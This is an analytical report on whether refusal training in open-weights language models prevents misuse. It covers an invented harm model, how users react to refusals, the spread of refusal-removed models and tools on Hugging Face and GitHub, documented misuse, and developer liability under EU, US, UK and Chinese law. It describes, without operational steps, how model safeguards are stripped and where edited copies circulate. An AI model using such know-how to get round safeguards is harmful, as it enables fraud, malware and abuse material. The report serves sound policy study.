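Suppose a hypothetical 1,000 people ask an open-weights model for help with something harmful, and it refuses. Most are casual users who asked on impulse. Some are persistent and will spend some time looking for a way around the refusal. Others are determined, with a plan, and will keep going.

| Group | People | Harm per person | Share who stop if edited models are hard to find | Share who stop if they are easy to find |
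|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 700 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Persistent | 250 | 5 | 20% | 4% |
| Determined | 50 | 200 | 0% | 0% |

If nobody stopped, the total harm would be 700 + 1,250 + 10,000, or 11,950 units. When edited models are hard to find, 420 casual people and 50 persistent ones stop, which is 47% of the people. But they would have done only 670 units of harm, so refusals prevent 5.6% of the total. When edited models are easy to find, refusals stop 29% of the people and prevent 2.8% of the harm.

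Refusals could therefore stop nearly half of a model's would-be misusers yet prevent hardly any harm, so their defenders and sceptics could both be right. In this example, easy access halves the harm that refusals prevent.

The result depends heavily on how much harm the determined people do. If each of them would do 10 units instead of 200, the total falls to 2,450, and the same refusals prevent 27% of it when access is hard and 13% when it is easy. This amount probably varies by type of misuse. A few people with a weapon that could kill thousands would account for nearly all the expected harm from weapons. Harassment involves many people each doing a moderate amount of harm, so refusals could prevent a larger share of it even if people stopped at the same rates.

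The result also depends on the assumption that no determined person ever gives up. If one of the 50 gave up, that would prevent as much harm as stopping 200 casual people, and the share of harm prevented under hard access would rise from 5.6% to 7.3%.

### What people do after a refusal

Nobody appears to have measured how many would-be misusers give up when an open-weights model refuses. The nearest evidence comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who used logs of real conversations with 15 models on public websites to measure whether people keep talking to a chatbot after it refuses.

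Kireyev used the randomness in how models write to estimate whether a refusal affects if a person sends another message after the model's first reply. A model may refuse a request from one person and answer a nearly identical request from another, so any difference in what the two people do next is probably due to the refusal. A simple comparison would be misleading, because people who make risky requests differ from people who don't. Kireyev's method assumes that the wording of a request and its estimated risk capture everything else that matters. The study included only requests that an automatic moderation system had rated as at least slightly risky.

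Thirteen combinations of model and conversation log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made people less likely to continue the conversation, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The largest effect was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these six, involving GPT-3.5, people seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, by 8.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who tried the refused request again.

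Even the largest effect means that refusals drove away, on balance, about one person in six. The invented example concerns a different quantity, the share of would-be misusers who stop, which could be higher or lower than these figures. Some people who left may have taken the same request to another model, and some who stayed may have dropped it and asked about something else. People also leave when they have got what they wanted, which makes the effect of a refusal look smaller. Many of the slightly risky requests were also presumably innocent.

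The effect of refusals could also differ between a website and a downloaded copy. Someone using a website may worry that the company will notice a harmful request and close the account, while someone running a model at home can repeat the request as often as they like without that worry. Since models refuse partly at random, repetition alone will sometimes work.

People dislike refusals, which gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Kireyev cites a study of about 50,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers, in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for other answers. He also cites a loosely analogous study of failures by ordinary chatbots. In about 45% of the cases where users abandoned the chatbot for good, they left after a single failure to make progress, and in 90% they left after three or fewer. Small obstacles may therefore put people off quickly,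 but users who give up on a chatbot may still pursue their aim another way.

There is better evidence that many casual misusers exist, although it concerns image tools. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an experiment in which AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published a decoy tool that appeared to edit pictures but only recorded users' requests. Within a week it had collected 1,081 submissions, and 73% were sexual, although the tool was not labelled as being for adult content. Most of the sexual requests asked it to undress the person in an uploaded picture.

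The decoy never refused anyone, so the experiment can't show how many people a refusal would have stopped. It suggests that many people will make a harmful request when a tool is available and seems likely to comply. The deterrence argument is about people like these, who may have put very little effort into reaching the tool.

Some people do keep trying after a model refuses. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by WXXI News, describes a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted a model's help with scam calls and asked how to get around its safeguards. Another user recommended a tool that removes refusals from models. This is only one case, but it shows that people don't need to know about refusal removal in advance.

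### How easily people can find an edited model

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of supply. The researchers searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They counted 3,471 original edited models and 8,164 repackaged copies, usually compressed to fit on an ordinary computer.

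The people who edit models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts had published original edited models, and 61% of those had published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public, so anyone can ask for an edited model in a particular format.

According to 10a Labs, average output rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338 after an automated removal tool was released in November 2025, and the tool accounted for more than half of all new originals in its first month.

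This may not have made edited models much easier to get. Someone who wants to misuse one needs only a single good copy that runs on their hardware, so the 338th model in a month adds little. The number of new applications built on edited models is more informative. It rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the removal tool existed.

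10a Labs connects this growth with the spread of a program that lets people download and run a model with one command. The program's catalogue includes edited models, and 30% of the applications use one family of them that the program offers by default. The timing suggests that access depends more on how easy edited models are to download and run than on how quickly models can be edited, though it doesn't prove that the program caused the growth.

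Access therefore depends a lot on how someone uses AI. A person who runs models at home has already installed a program and chosen a model from a list, and choosing an edited one is hardly any more work. Even the lower stopping rates in the invented example may be too high for that person. A person who only uses a chatbot in somebody else's product may never have heard of edited models and would have to learn how to run one.

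Users who find an edited model may also find that it works poorly. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so someone who picked one at random might still be refused about a quarter of the time. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the edited models and copies have between 3 and 8 billion weights, because models of that size run on ordinary laptops. These are the easiest for casual users to run, but they are also among the least capable. In the experiment by Carleo and colleagues, a model at the bottom of that range agreed to write flawed code but often failed to do it.

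#### Paid access and chat services

The company that sells access to an edited version of GLM-5.3 also offers customers a moderation layer that lets them add their own restrictions, according to SC Media. It is working on ways to prevent violent uses. Its co-founder argues that defenders need such models to imitate attackers, while critics expect people to use them for harm. Security firms are also divided, and some prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

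10a Labs describes another company that sells edited models alongside well-known commercial ones and charges 20 cents per million input tokens for one edited model. The company commissioned an edited model from an established maker and reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. Hobbyists then repackaged that model 73 times, so a model made for paying customers may soon be available to everyone for free.

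10a Labs also found 110 applications that refer to Telegram, a messaging service where people can use an edited model by messaging it like any other contact. This kind of access is probably the most likely to reach casual users.

Paid access may make edited models easier to use without making every kind of misuse easier, if the companies selling it screen and monitor their customers.

### What hosting platforms allow

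Hugging Face bans some harmful content, but its position on models edited to remove refusals is unclear. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy as of May 2026, which prohibits content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The quoted wording does not mention refusal removal. It may or may not cover a general-purpose model that would write malicious code if asked, depending on how one reads "attempts".

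According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps before they upload content to reduce the risk that people could use it to produce sexual material involving children or material that supports terrorism. Someone who removes all of a model's refusals and adds no other safeguard would struggle to show they had done this. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts for violations.

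The policy fits edited language models poorly, perhaps because it is based on consent. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* applies that principle both to what users see on the site and to how people's identities are represented. A tool for making sexual pictures of a real person clearly violates it, but an edited language model violates no one's consent unless someone uses it to do so.

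In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) treat uploading uncensored models as a violation. They note that Hugging Face does not look for such models itself and acts only when users report them.

More recent reporting is consistent with selective enforcement. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in Transformer that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. It took down one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. The platform may be acting against models advertised for harm while tolerating those that merely don't refuse. Stokel-Walker questions whether Hugging Face is following its own policy, and considers this more pressing since Nvidia bought the company.

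Clear rules aren't always enforced. In an earlier report, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer found dozens of image models on Hugging Face that were explicitly designed to produce pornographic pictures of celebrities, which the site's policy forbids. AI Forensics also found almost nothing to prevent people from uploading such tools.

The code-sharing site GitHub hosts one widely used tool for removing refusals. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but permits code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value, The Irish Times reports.

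#### What taking models down would achieve

Removing the original upload of an edited model does little, because copies remain elsewhere. 10a Labs found that an account with 936 repackaged copies had disappeared from Hugging Face after the data was collected, but downstream copies of its models were still circulating. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms.

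People may also organise to save what a platform removes. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, decided to ban models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users coordinated to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Edited language models are just as easy to copy as image models, and the developer of the removal tool told NPR that he was working to keep it available whatever the platforms do.

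Takedowns could still be worthwhile if they made edited models harder to find. In the invented example, refusals prevented twice as much harm when edited models were hard to access, even though determined people were unaffected. 10a Labs points out that because a few accounts do most of the repackaging, changes involving those accounts would affect more of the supply than removing individual originals. But other people might take over the repackaging, since much of it is automated. Nobody seems to have measured whether any takedown reduced the number of people using edited models.

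### Downloads, users and harm

Counts of models and downloads are the figures that appear most often in this dispute. The removal tool's developer told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 edited models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and the number of downloads isn't the number of users. One person may download several versions of a model and use none of them for long, and software can download the same file repeatedly.

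Download counts can also understate use, because one copy can serve many people. Lin and colleagues mention a role-play service, built on an uncensored model, that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

The 13 million downloads cover roughly six months, or about 2 million a month across all models edited with the tool. The larger unedited gpt-oss model alone was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The two figures cover different periods and may not count downloads in the same way, but edited copies still appear to be a minority of open-weights model downloads.

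Some large figures in this area describe models that were never edited. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, the most popular of which had more than 19 million downloads. But they counted any model without proper safeguards, and the most popular was a base model that, by their own account, never had moderation. The figure shows how many people download models with few safeguards, but not how many look for an edited model after a refusal.

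Harm is even harder to measure than use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These included applications designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each.

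A single language model classified the applications, and nobody checked the results against human judgement. The classification covers only what an application is for, so a malicious one may have had no users or thousands. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Most were probably small projects that few people noticed, though stars are a poor measure of use, especially for software people don't want to be seen using.

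### What people run on their own machines

Most use of models on people's own computers goes unobserved, because a downloaded model works without an internet connection and sends nothing back to its developer. Nobody knows how many people run edited models at home, how many run unedited ones, or what either group asks for.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, offers a rare but partial view of which models people run locally. Some people who run models locally leave their machines open to the internet, often by changing a single setting. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, all from mainstream developers.

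At least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, used standard prompts written to switch off a model's safeguards. The true number may be higher because the researchers could see only the prompts that were exposed.

These figures don't show how many people use edited models. The 201 cases concern prompts rather than weights, and an edited copy of Llama still counts as part of the Llama family. If anything, an owner who relies on such a prompt may be running an unedited model, since a well-edited one would need it less. The sample is also unusual because careful people, including careful criminals, would not leave their machines exposed.

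Reuters reports that the researchers found potentially illicit uses, including hacking, harassment, fraud, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. Outsiders can also misuse a model without installing one, because many of the exposed machines require no password. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these machines to produce spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity.

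### Documented misuse

Lin and colleagues looked for misuse in places outsiders can examine. They found 188 web applications in seven directories of AI tools, 52 of which ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 applications on GitHub and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Forum users mainly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Some of the role-play in the applications involved children.

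Experienced forum members also taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots, and shared scripts for doing so. This makes the distinction between casual and persistent misusers less clear, since someone with little skill can use the work of more skilled people.

The evidence on terrorism is thinner. WXXI News, citing a non-profit that monitors extremism, reported that a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. WXXI didn't report whether the model gave a usable answer or whether the person took the plan any further.

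These cases show that people use models without refusals for harmful purposes, but even a long list of them wouldn't show how many people refusals deter. Everyone in these cases had already obtained such a model or was looking for one. Someone who gave up after a refusal would leave no record in a forum or a directory of applications.

The kind of misuse affects how much harm refusals could prevent. Most of the documented cases involve sexual content, fraud and computer crime, where many people may each do some harm. In the invented example, refusals prevented a larger share of the harm when many people each did some of it. But wanting sexual content may be one of the most common reasons to look for an edited model, and regular users have good reason to keep looking until they find one. Refusals may therefore stop few of the people behind the most common kind of misuse.

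Besides making a person harder to deter, edited models could increase the harm that person does. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some edited models respond to violent plans with cheerful enthusiasm. He worries about the effect on someone with nobody else to talk to. An unedited model that refuses doesn't give that encouragement, which might matter most for someone who has not yet decided what to do. Hunter was describing answers he had seen from edited models, and there seem to be no studies of how such answers affect what people do.

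## Refusals and the developer's legal exposure

If refusals exist "to avoid lawsuits", they should improve a developer's position in court. Whether they do depends on the kind of harm, the country, and whether someone removed the refusals before the harm happened. No prominent court ruling deals with a model edited to remove refusals, though lower-court cases can go unnoticed. For now, lawyers have to argue from the wording of new statutes and from older cases about machines.

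### One harm by two routes

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a language model, and an attacker uses the model to write malware that destroys a stranger's family photographs. In one case, the released model wrote the malware when asked. In the other, the released model would have refused, but a third party had removed its refusals and published the copy that the attacker used.

The attacker is liable in both cases under ordinary civil and criminal law. But attackers are often anonymous or have no money, so the stranger may want compensation from someone else. She could rely on two kinds of law.

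To win a negligence claim, an injured person would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in her position. She would also have to show that the developer failed to take that care and that this caused her loss. Under EU product liability law, she would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless.

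Under either kind of law, the developer's liability depends partly on whether it should have expected this misuse. If someone edited the model, a court may also ask whether the edit was a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough to shift responsibility to the person who made it.

### When the released model does the harm

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Models released in the EU before then, such as gpt-oss and Llama 3.3, remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

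A file of weights may not count as a product even under the new rules. The legislation site Lexaris reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage before the binding articles) that excludes information and "the mere source code of software". The same recital treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A court would probably regard a ready-to-run model as software, but a developer could argue that bare weights are only data, or that the malware was information.

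The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software doesn't qualify just because it is free of charge, since a company can give it away in the course of its business. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A hobbyist who publishes a model may therefore be exempt, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services probably would not be.

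A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The stranger could argue that people are entitled to expect a general-purpose chatbot not to write working malware for anyone who asks plainly. The court would consider how the developer presented the model, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and which safety rules applied. A later model with better refusals would not by itself make the earlier one defective.

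Under strict product liability, refusal training helps the developer only if it works. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so a developer that tried hard to train refusals can still lose if the released model was defective. Evidence of effort is more useful in a negligence case.

#### Proving the claim

The stranger would have to prove the defect, her loss and the link between them. That could be difficult for someone with no access to the developer's tests, so the Directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the model was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

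This makes internal tests of refusals legally significant, though they may not have been when the developer ran them. They could help the developer if the results are good, or the stranger if they show that the model often complied with plain requests for malware.

#### What the Directive does not cover

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The stranger's photographs qualify. If the same malware destroyed a company's servers, the company could not claim, because only natural persons can. Someone who lost their savings to a scam written by the model probably couldn't claim either, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

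These rules therefore do not cover much of the documented misuse of models without refusals, including most fraud and attacks on businesses. Victims may still have a claim in negligence or under other national laws, which the Directive leaves in place.

#### Claims in American courts

In the United States, it is less clear whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. She treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling concerned a hosted service and came early in the case, before any final judgment on the facts.

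*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of another teenager filed in California in August 2025, also concerns a hosted chatbot. Neither lawsuit involves edited weights. Both are closer to the situation in which someone uses the model as released, because the plaintiffs object to how a company's own chatbot behaved.

### When someone has removed the refusals

If someone has edited the model to remove its refusals, the developer has an additional defence under the European Union's product liability rules. A manufacturer isn't liable if it shows that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. The developer could argue that the original model refused to write malware and that the person who edited it created the defect.

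The stranger's best reply is that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were so easy to remove. Young's measurements of edited models would support this argument. The developer could respond that nobody has found a way to make refusals survive determined editing, so people aren't entitled to expect that durability. The stranger could then argue that the developer should have left the relevant knowledge out of the training data or kept the weights private.

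The developer couldn't easily use the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge at the time, because researchers have been publishing ways to remove refusals for years.

If the court found the original model defective, the criminal's part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owed the stranger, because the Directive rules out such a reduction when a defect and a third party's act both cause the damage. The developer could try to recover some of the money from the editor if the editor was also liable. But if a user edited the model and was then harmed by it, the court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own fault.

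#### Permission and control

An exception to the defence that the defect arose later could cause problems for developers of open-weights models. The defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, or from a substantial modification, within the manufacturer's control. "Control" includes authorising or consenting to a third party's modification of the product.

A permissive open-source licence allows anyone to modify the model. On a literal reading, the developer has authorised the edit, which puts it within the developer's control. A developer would answer that permitting modification in general is different from consenting to the removal of safeguards. That seems reasonable, but the Directive's articles don't settle the point.

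The editor's liability depends on the same wording. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, is liable as a manufacturer. If the licence brings the edit within the developer's control, this rule doesn't apply to the editor.

#### Foreseeing the edit

Product safety rules may define a substantial modification for a particular kind of product. Where they don't, the Directive requires that the change affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and that it also alter the hazard or increase the risk. DataGuidance notes that software changes can also qualify.

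Removing refusals will often increase the risk. But if a developer predicts this in its risk assessment for a new model, much as OpenAI did in its model card for gpt-oss, the edit may not count as substantial, because the developer foresaw it. A candid developer could then find it harder to shift responsibility to whoever removed the refusals.

The editor might still be liable, because the Directive also counts someone as a manufacturer if they present themselves as one by putting their name or trademark on a product. A company that sells an edited model under its own brand fits this description well, but a hobbyist who uploads a free copy may not be acting commercially.

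#### The host

A site that hosts the edited copy is further removed from the harm. A distributor can become liable if the victim can't identify a responsible firm in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule covers some online marketplaces. It is unclear whether a model-hosting site would count as either, because most edited copies are shared for free rather than sold.

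| Who | Harm with the released model | Harm with an edited copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable if the model was defective when released | Disputed; depends on what counts as the defect and whether the developer controlled the edit |
| Editor | Not involved | Probably liable if selling the copy under its own name; a hobbyist may be exempt |
| Host | Liable only in limited circumstances | The same, with more doubt because many uploads are free |
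| Attacker | Liable under national law | Liable under national law |

The table covers the new EU rules, except for the attacker.

### American cases about missing guards

For decades, American courts have heard cases in which customers removed the guards from dangerous machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a firm had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to work faster, and an employee injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable. It reasoned that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone deliberately bypasses a built-in safety feature, even if the manufacturer foresaw the change.

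If this applied to language models, refusals would have legal value even though people can remove them. A developer that released a model with refusals could compare them to the guard on the machine, an argument that would be unavailable to a developer that left them out.

New York's courts later limited the protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a worker was hurt using a forklift whose overhead guard someone had removed. The court let the claim continue because of evidence that the manufacturer had designed the forklift to be usable without the guard. Someone harmed by a model whose refusals were removed could make a similar argument, since companies publish open weights partly so that others can modify them. The developer would answer that it intended people to adapt the model to new tasks, not to remove its refusals.

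*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) concerned a meat grinder whose guard a grocery had removed. The court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn users of the danger of operating a machine without its guard, even if the removal ruled out a design-defect claim. A warning might be less useful with a language model, because the victim of malware written with the model would never see it. It would still help a business that edited its own copy and didn't know what else had changed.

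These cases bind only courts in New York, and they concern machines that injured their operators. Courts in some other states give more weight to whether a manufacturer could have foreseen an alteration. Developers would be in a weaker position in those states, because they know that people remove refusals from most models soon after release.

#### Refusals as evidence of care

In a negligence case, a developer can cite refusal training as evidence that it took some care. The victim can reply that the developer knew how easily people remove refusals and should have done more. The attacker's crime doesn't necessarily end the developer's responsibility. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a defendant can still be liable for harm caused by a third party's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

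American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Courts use this as a way of thinking about the problem more than as a calculation.

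Suppose a model released without refusals would lead to $10 million of harm. In the earlier invented example, refusals prevented 2.8% of the harm when edited copies were easy to find, which would be $280,000 here. If refusal training cost $100,000, a developer that left it out would be careless by this test, even though nearly all the harm would have happened anyway.

In negligence at least, refusals protect a developer best if they also prevent some harm. If they never prevented any misuse, a victim would struggle to show that leaving them out had caused her loss, because had the developer included them, the attacker would have found a copy with the refusals removed. The developer would then need less legal cover. This is a problem for sceptics who claim both that refusals do not reduce misuse and that they serve as legal cover.

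Both claims can still be partly true. A developer may want refusals because they make it look responsible to a jury, or because defending against even a weak lawsuit is expensive. Regulators may also require safeguards without proof that a particular person was harmed.

### Licences and terms of use

A model's licence can set terms for users, but it has limited effect on people who never agreed to it. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and disclaims most liability. The revised Product Liability Directive makes such disclaimers ineffective against an injured person, though they may still matter between businesses.

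Some licences restrict editing. Meta's acceptable-use policies for recent Llama models forbid users from circumventing or removing safety measures. Someone who breaks such a term may lose the right to use the model and could face a claim from Meta. But a company would have to find that person first, and suing one hobbyist would not recall the copies others had downloaded.

The restriction may be more useful as a defence. A developer that has forbidden refusal removal can argue more convincingly that it did not authorise or consent to the edit, which matters under the Directive's definition of control. That argument would be weaker if the developer knew people were ignoring the term and never enforced it.

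Terms of use also can't replace technical safeguards where the law requires them. The Irish law firm William Fry says in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate under the EU's new bans on certain sexual material.

### An EU ban that mentions refusal training

The clearest legal reason to train some refusals is that the European Union bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added these bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

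A company breaks the rules for providers if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if the system's design or abilities make the output foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking account of foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

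A recital lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, alongside cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. To be adequate, safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently less likely. A developer therefore needs evidence that its refusals work. William Fry advises providers to document the foreseeable risks, their tests of the safeguards and their responses to reports of misuse.

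The bans cover realistic images, video, audio and similar material, so they mostly concern models that can produce more than text. They have little bearing on a text-only model's refusal to write malware. They also apply to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is only one component of a system, so a developer that published only weights might argue that it had not supplied a complete system. But the recital mentions open-source releases, which suggests that legislators expected the bans to apply to at least some of them.

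#### Whether an edit is "significant"

Much of a developer's legal exposure for an open-weights model depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. On one reading, significance is a matter of effort. Removing refusals in ten minutes with an automated tool is then arguably not significant, so the original developer should have planned for it. If so, refusals alone might not be an adequate safeguard, and developers would have more reason to clean their training data.

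On another reading, an edit's significance depends on its effect. Removing a central safeguard changes how a model responds to every kind of harmful request, which sounds significant however little time it takes. The developer would then be responsible mainly for the unedited model and for ways around its safeguards that don't involve such an edit, such as ordinary jailbreaks.

The wording fits the second reading fairly well, because it refers to a technical modification rather than to how hard it is to make one. But neither the ban nor the recital defines "significant". The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

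Before legislators settled the text, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that open-source providers that take appropriate precautions should not be liable for jailbreaks and misuse by third parties if their systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The final law gives them only some of this protection, through the test of reasonable safeguards. When people get round the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. For open weights, this might mean publishing a better version and warning users about the old one.

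#### Editors, users and fines

An editor that commercially supplies a system without safeguards can itself break the ban. If a company sells access to an edited model that can make realistic pictures, removing the refusals doesn't automatically make the service illegal, but the company would need other effective safeguards, such as filters on the images.

A business that uses such a system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the prohibited material, so using an edited model to make lawful pictures does not break it. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts individuals engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity from users' obligations. National criminal law still applies to them.

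National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and The Brussels Times reports that individuals can also go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is €140 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two limits, so the maximum for a firm with a turnover of €5 million is €350,000.

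A developer that trains refusals because of these rules is partly trying to avoid legal trouble, as the sceptic claims. But an authority can fine the developer even if no victim sues, and safeguards, including refusals, satisfy these rules only if they make prohibited output less likely.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties, but not from the other two.

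The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including with adversarial tests. The Act doesn't specifically require refusals. But under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers should use safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and take into account how they release the model.

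Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the larger gpt-oss model, a third would be about 700,000 hours of chip time. Removing refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever removes them would not take on a provider's duties under this test.

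Someone who turns a system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting it to screen job applicants, becomes the provider of that system, and the original provider no longer counts as such. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider must share documentation and known failure modes with the new one, unless it has clearly specified that its system should not be made high-risk. Removing refusals doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, because that depends mainly on what people use the system for.

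### Refusals in other countries' laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its provision on securing weights concerns unreleased weights. The Act doesn't require refusal training or assign responsibility for edited copies. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care over their models, including some modified copies, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

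UK lawmakers have focused on the model's purpose. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. Someone who adapted a model for that purpose would clearly risk prosecution. The offence might not cover someone who removed all of a model's refusals for another reason, even if the edited copy could produce such images.

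China's rules come closest to requiring refusals directly. In a 2024 technical document, the country's cybersecurity standards committee tells companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their models should refuse. The models must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these, and no more than 5% of questions from another bank that they should answer. Many of the prohibited subjects are political.

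These requirements apply to services offered to the public in China, not to someone running a downloaded copy elsewhere. But a Chinese company that offers a chatbot at home and publishes the same weights abroad may have trained the model to refuse certain requests to satisfy its government. Foreign users would then get those refusals too, although no law where they live requires them.

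## Refusal training and default behaviour

A model's default behaviour is what it does for people who have not edited it. Foreign users encounter this behaviour when they get refusals designed for China's rules. Refusal training affects everyone who uses an unedited model, and some of these users would be better off with fewer refusals.

### Who meets the default

Many people use a model that someone else chose. A shop may install one on its website to answer customers' questions, and a company may build a chat application on an open-weights model without telling users. A model can also work as an agent, which operates other software to do tasks such as reading email or running code. Its default behaviour then affects the people whose messages and files it handles, even if they never use it. None of these people can edit the weights, and the firm that installed the model may have no reason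 to.

Nobody knows what share of the models in use are unedited. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weights models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, which makes their use hard to track. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a rough breakdown of Hugging Face downloads, with fine-tuned models accounting for 21%, models with further pretraining for 16%, and compressed models for 4%.

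These figures don't show how many models kept their refusals. Someone who fine-tunes a model on medical records isn't trying to remove its refusals, and a developer's own chat model may count as derived because it was built from a base model. Counts of derived models are also incomplete. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, leaves out copies repackaged for home computers and any derivative with five or fewer downloads.

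A deployed model may be the original, a copy adapted for another purpose, or an edited model. Users of an adapted copy get the default behaviour only if it survives the adaptation.

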